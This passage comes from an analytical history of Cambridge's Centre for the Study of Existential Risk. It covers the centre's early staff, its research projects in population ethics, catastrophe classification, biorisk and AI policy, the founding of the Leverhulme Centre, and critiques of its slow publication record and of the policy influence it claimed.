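Four of the eight had trained mainly in philosophy, two in law or international relations, and two in ecology. In the exchange with leplen, Ó hÉigeartaigh had named the qualifications that seemed to him most obviously relevant, which were computer science and mathematics for AI, biology and informatics for synthetic biology, epidemiology for pandemics, and climate modelling or physics for geoengineering. Avin could write software and Liu knew mathematical logic, but none of the eight was an AI researcher, a virologist, an epidemiologist or a climate modeller.

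In the CSER update, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that philosophy and social science made up a large part of the first successful grants, which he attributed partly to the centre's initial reputation, leadership and opportunities. He expected later grants to pay for more scientists, technologists and specialists in governing technology, while the work in philosophy and social science continued.

The grants mattered. The Templeton project supported at least five of the eight, including Liu and Wintle, who had answered the call for the other project. CSER listed philosophy or philosophy of science among the relevant disciplines for all three autumn research posts. But two of the three people it hired in the spring, when it could choose almost anyone, were also philosophers. Three appointments are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the funders' conditions were not the main reason CSER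 hired philosophers. Price was a philosopher, CRASSH was a centre for the humanities and social sciences, and the general questions CSER wanted to answer first were largely philosophical. CSER could win funding for this work and supervise it itself, but it had been unable to do either for the geoengineering proposal.

The team suited the first strand of the agenda but had too little expertise for the second. An ethicist can work out how much society should pay to reduce the risk from an engineered virus, but someone else has to estimate the size of that risk. CSER tried to fill the gaps through collaborations, including one with Cambridge's machine learning group on technical AI safety. In summer 2016 it was about to interview for a postdoc in biological risk, and it particularly wanted people with deep knowledge of AI, geoengineering, biological or nuclear risk, or forecasting.

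### The project manager

Ó hÉigeartaigh drew most attention to one of the four posts in the autumn round, the academic project manager, which he called the centre's "biggest bottleneck". The manager would coordinate the research projects, explain their results to funders, officials and companies, help the postdocs and professors raise money, and contribute to the centre's media and policy strategy. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been doing most of this himself, with little support, while also recruiting the team. Each new postdoc would add to the work, because the centre expected its researchers to organise workshops, write reports for government and find collaborators.

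CSER wanted somebody with a doctorate or equivalent experience who would combine academic and administrative duties. This suited a job that required understanding philosophy, biology and AI well enough to present them all. It may also have made the post easier to pay for from a research grant, because most of the centre's grants did not cover operations staff.

Rhodes took the job. She had studied the international governance of biotechnology at the University of Manchester from 2008 to 2015, according to CRASSH's *Catherine Rhodes*. At CSER she was responsible for both project management and work on biological risk, an area where the centre had few researchers, so she could spend only part of her time on management. By the summer of 2016 the centre was preparing to recruit an administrator and another academic project manager.

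## What the first projects studied and produced

In the summer of 2016, CSER listed ten priority areas of research, from decision theory to climate risk. Only one, horizon scanning, had led to a published paper. Currie's project had barely begun, and several others had only drafts or planned workshops. Most of the first results appeared in 2017 and 2018.

### Sorting catastrophes by what fails

Avin led a group project on what different catastrophes have in common. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues split every scenario into three parts. Researchers had mostly studied one danger at a time, tracing the path from the first event to mass death.

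The first is a critical system, one whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the water and carbon cycles, the organs of the body and the food supply. The second is the way the failure spreads, such as by wind, air travel or a computer network. A bad harvest in one region becomes a global catastrophe only if something carries the damage further. The third is the human failure to prevent or limit the harm.

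If a large asteroid that nobody could deflect hit Earth, the dust it threw up could spread around the world and block sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could also darken the sky and starve people. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, and Avin and colleagues argue that these methods may deserve more attention than they first seem to.

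The group used this method to compare eight scenarios and six ways of reducing risk. The comparison is useful for finding overlaps, but it is not enough on its own to set priorities. A measure that helps against three very unlikely disasters may be worth less than one that helps against a single likely disaster, and the group accepts that probability, effectiveness and cost all matter.

The tables also leave out the third part, human failure, because it would multiply the number of cases. They have a single entry for a natural pandemic, although an outbreak that vets failed to spot calls for different remedies from one that began with a laboratory accident. This omission matters because governments can do more about failures of prevention than about asteroids or volcanoes. Still, a 2024 anthology that reprinted Avin and colleagues' paper credits them with the framework for much of CSER's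 later research.

### Whether science rewards the wrong kind of work

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018), Currie argues that scientific careers reward caution in a subject that needs boldness. He distinguishes cold searches, in which a researcher works methodically through the answers closest to what already seems likely, from hot searches, in which the researcher jumps to distant ones. Most people asked to continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, although logic doesn't require it. A hot searcher would be more willing to try another answer.

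Currie defines a researcher's creativity by how likely they are to try a distant solution. A community can be creative even if its members are not, for example when groups of cautious researchers start from very different places.

Neither kind of search is always better. Philosophers of science sometimes model researchers as gamblers who choose between two machines with unknown payouts. Those who settle on one early may be stuck with the worse machine, while those who keep trying both give up winnings. Currie calls a field well adapted when its standards and rewards suit the problem it faces. Existential risks are complex, improbable and more or less unprecedented, so he thinks their study needs more hot searches than universities encourage.

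His argument works better for advanced AI than for dangers that scientists already understand fairly well, such as solar flares, where careful, methodical work may be the best approach. Academic incentives may not all favour caution, either. People with doctorates far outnumber professorships, so a young researcher might do better to gamble on a striking result than to produce solid, ordinary work.

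Currie describes his discussion of remedies as "a promissory note". Avin made a more definite proposal to award some research money by lottery among applications that pass a basic standard. This would make reviewers' taste for safe projects matter less, but reviewers could raise the standard until the lottery changed very little.

### What is lost if humanity ends

Beard and Dasgupta worked on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. One question is whether extinction is bad only because of the harm to the people who die, or also because later generations never live.

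In a talk at CSER in April 2016, *Extinction risk and population ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves compared three main theories (Greaves 2016). Totalists add up everybody's wellbeing, so they think extinction destroys an enormous amount of value. Averagists care about how well off people are on average, which makes the number of future people much less important. People who hold person-affecting views judge an act by how it affects particular people, and somebody who never exists has not obviously lost anything.

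Greaves concluded that extinction should be taken very seriously. She also thought extinction risk gave even totalists, whose theory normally favours more people, some reason to support a smaller population.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) took up the same question in reply to the philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick. Finneron-Burns and Frick argue that the good lives extinction would prevent do not make causing it any more wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek challenge an assumption about merely possible people that both arguments share.

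*On Theory X and What Matters Most*, by Beard and Kaczmarek, goes further. "Theory X" was Derek Parfit's name for a theory of population ethics that avoids the paradoxes of existing ones. One of these is the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Totalism implies this conclusion, which is a problem for anyone who relies on total wellbeing to explain why extinction is so bad. Some philosophers think no satisfactory theory is possible. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that Parfit had already found all the parts of one, and they show how to put them together.

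The work on cost-benefit analysis is harder to trace. CSER had advertised for someone to develop a version suited to extreme risks, but its list of work from the Templeton project includes no such paper. That is only weak evidence that nobody wrote one, because the list omits Avin's classification and Currie's paper on creativity, both of which the same grant supported.

### Decision theory and AI policy

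Liu and Price's project was called decision theory for advanced AI, but its first papers were about rational choice in general. Liu and Price asked whether people can assign a probability to their own choice while still making it. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to accept a job. A friend may think there is a 70% chance that she will. Liu and Price argue that Anna herself has no such probability until she has decided.

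Anna could win a bet on accepting the job simply by taking it, so the odds at which she would bet might reflect how much she wants the winnings and not what she expects to do. This answers the obvious objection that there must be some odds at which she would bet on accepting. The problem matters for AI because a machine that plans ahead may have to model itself as part of the world, including its own future decisions, though this work is still far from making such a machine safer.

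The AI policy work was more practical. FHI and CSER won a joint £1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder. CSER said the research would cover the long-term effects of AI, the strategic consequences of systems that outperform people in most areas, and policies that might reduce the danger.

CSER's share of the work was slow to start. In December 2015 it expected to hire an AI policy researcher the following spring, but by summer 2016 it was still unsure whether it would find a suitable one. Meanwhile, the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a four-day workshop with CSER on policies for responsible AI development.

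A later workshop organised by the two centres led to a 2018 report on how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. The University of Cambridge claims that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, delayed publishing some results in 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The claim comes from a submission designed to win credit for the university's research, and the recommendation was as much FHI's as CSER's. The university's evidence is a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, a coalition that CSER's staff had gone on to work with. The timing is consistent with the claim, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay.

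### The Leverhulme Centre

CSER's largest success in AI was helping to create another centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the new centre, more than three times what CSER had raised for its own three projects. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, credits CSER and CRASSH with "pivotal roles" in the proposal, which was one of four to succeed in a national competition.

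Price became director of the new centre, which had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that it would be independent of CSER and cover more ground. CSER's AI work concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence (machines much more intelligent than people). The new centre would also study autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence and the benefits of AI.

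When the new centre launched in October 2016, it took over much of the AI research that CSER might otherwise have done. It was about to recruit five postdocs in Cambridge to work on technical safety, forecasting, policy and philosophy. CSER also expected to raise money through the centre for further AI safety projects.

CSER got less of its leaders' time, because Price now ran two centres and Ó hÉigeartaigh spent much of 2016 and 2017 getting the second one going, just as CSER's own team was settling in. This was probably still worthwhile for AI research, because the Leverhulme grant offered ten years of funding, while CSER's money was due to run out in 2018.

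### The flu debate and biological engineering

In March 2015, before it had any postdocs, CSER opened a monthly seminar series with a debate on whether research into how bird flu might spread between people is worth the risk. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, thought it was not. Hebden reports that Lipsitch accepted that an accidental release was unlikely but calculated that the resulting pandemic could kill more than a billion people. Combining the two, he estimated that each year of this research in one laboratory would lead to 2,000 or more expected deaths.

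A one-in-500,000 chance of killing a billion people gives the same figure of 2,000 expected deaths. Lipsitch told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate was off by a factor of 1,000. If the estimate were 1,000 times too high, each laboratory would still cause an average of two deaths a year.

Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had worked on one of the disputed studies, replied that the world needed the knowledge. He said it would help scientists judge how well vaccines would work and help governments decide whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic, such as by stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry.

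Lipsitch estimated how many deaths the research could be expected to cause, but Smith did not estimate how many it could prevent. By Lipsitch's figures, a year's research in one laboratory would be expected to save more lives than it took if it cut the chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic by more than one in 500,000. The case for the research therefore depends largely on whether governments would act on the findings and whether safer research could provide the same information.

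CSER's own biological work began in earnest when Rhodes arrived. She wrote about how international institutions manage risk and how to reconcile scientists' freedom with their responsibility to prevent misuse. CSER planned a workshop for October 2016 on gene drives, genetic changes that spread quickly through wild populations because offspring inherit them unusually often. A gene drive might help control mosquitoes that carry malaria, but it could also spread into a country that had not agreed to its use.

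CSER planned a horizon scan of bioengineering for November. A year later, Wintle, Rhodes, Sutherland, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others published a list of twenty emerging issues in biological engineering. This was the clearest case of a CSER project going from plan to publication.

Wintle was also helping to develop IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a method for structured expert elicitation, which means collecting expert judgements in a way meant to limit bias. Experts study a question and give their own answers, compare reasons, and then make new estimates in private for the organisers to combine. The discussion lets them catch mistakes, and the private estimates make it harder for a senior or forceful colleague to sway the group.

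### Waterbirds, climate and the Vatican

In Amano's best-known early result, he, Sutherland and others reported in *Nature* that the success of waterbird conservation around the world depends on effective governance. This is useful evidence about how to protect wildlife, but it is not an estimate of the chance of a sudden ecosystem collapse, which CSER had asked Amano to produce.

CSER's climate work was mostly workshops. It planned two for October 2016, one on using machine learning and statistics to develop indicators of climate risk and one on how investors might influence companies. Its main concern was extreme warming. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the Global Environment* cites a highly uncertain estimate by economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that, if emissions stay fairly high, there is about a 10% chance of eventual warming of 6°C and a 3% chance of 10°C.

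CSER's most ambitious claim about its environmental work concerns a workshop held before it had a research team. Dasgupta and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences ran the workshop at the Vatican in May 2014, and afterwards he urged the Pope in person to speak about climate change. A report followed in April 2015, and the Pope's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*, came the month after. CSER lists the workshop among its own activities, and the University of Cambridge presents it as a notable example of the centre's influence on policy.

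Dasgupta already had ties to CSER, as an investigator on its failed European bid. But the university also writes that research by CSER's philosophers made all the achievements in its submission possible. That is hard to believe of the workshop, which Dasgupta, an economist, helped to organise sixteen months before the first postdoc arrived. He and his fellow organisers deserve the credit. CSER can reasonably say that one of its senior academics was involved, but not that its research influenced the Pope.

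### The December 2016 conference

CSER brought its subjects together at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, from 12 to 14 December 2016. CRASSH (2016) announced one day on AI, one on biodiversity, climate and other environmental risks, and one on bioengineering. On each day, participants would discuss what was known about the risks, what they could learn from earlier efforts to deal with them, and what to do next.

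This gave the three subjects equal time, although CSER's own staff did not cover them equally. Rhodes, for example, was its only researcher on biological risk, so CSER brought in outside speakers. Its recordings from the biology sessions include talks by Jo Husbands on research that could be misused and by Zabta Shinwari on teaching young scientists to act responsibly. Claire Craig, who had co-written the British government's cautious 2014 report on innovation, gave a keynote on extreme risks and policy.

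Many of the talks became papers in a special issue of the journal *Futures*. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, highlights several that criticise the field's interest in sudden disasters. Hin-Yan Liu and his co-authors describe "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through many connected problems. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza worry most about ecosystems that could collapse in ways nobody understands. Both papers support Avin's decision to study the systems that fail as well as the events that damage them.

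In another paper, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan recommended an all-party parliamentary group, an informal association of British politicians, to speak for future generations. They soon launched one, in January 2018. The University of Cambridge quotes a member of the group's secretariat as saying that the group would not exist without CSER's research. CSER hosted the secretariat for the first year, so the statement is not independent, but the research is linked much more directly to the group than to the encyclical.

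### Whether the output was slow

At the time of the conference, CSER's website still listed no published research. A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors found this disappointing after several years, but gave CSER credit for helping to win the Leverhulme grant. In 2017 the reviewer noted that some papers were online. By 2018 the centre had published more, but the reviewer worried that its choice of topics was too eclectic.

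Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that CSER had been doing research for only a year at the time of the first review. He wrote that most of the postdocs started in mid-2016, that they were new to the subject, and that their papers then had to go through peer review. He thought 2018 gave a better idea of what the centre could normally produce.

The reviewer put the start dates a little late, since five of the eight postdocs were due to be in place by April 2016, but he was right about the delay. The group presented *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* at the December 2016 conference and submitted it to *Futures* in May 2017, and the journal accepted it in February 2018. His point about openness was stronger. CSER had promised in summer 2016 that papers would be "online shortly", and it could have posted drafts while the journals considered them.

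Counting papers also makes CSER's work on extreme risks look larger than it was. In reply to the 2018 review, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed fourteen more publications by the centre's researchers. Four were about conservation or farming and two about the evolution of brains and behaviour. CSER's list for the Templeton project also includes Amano's paper on language barriers in science and a conservation scan for 2016, though Wintle was only due to arrive early that year. This is normal, since researchers bring unfinished work to new jobs and keep up their old interests, but CSER produced much less on the questions it had hired them to answer.
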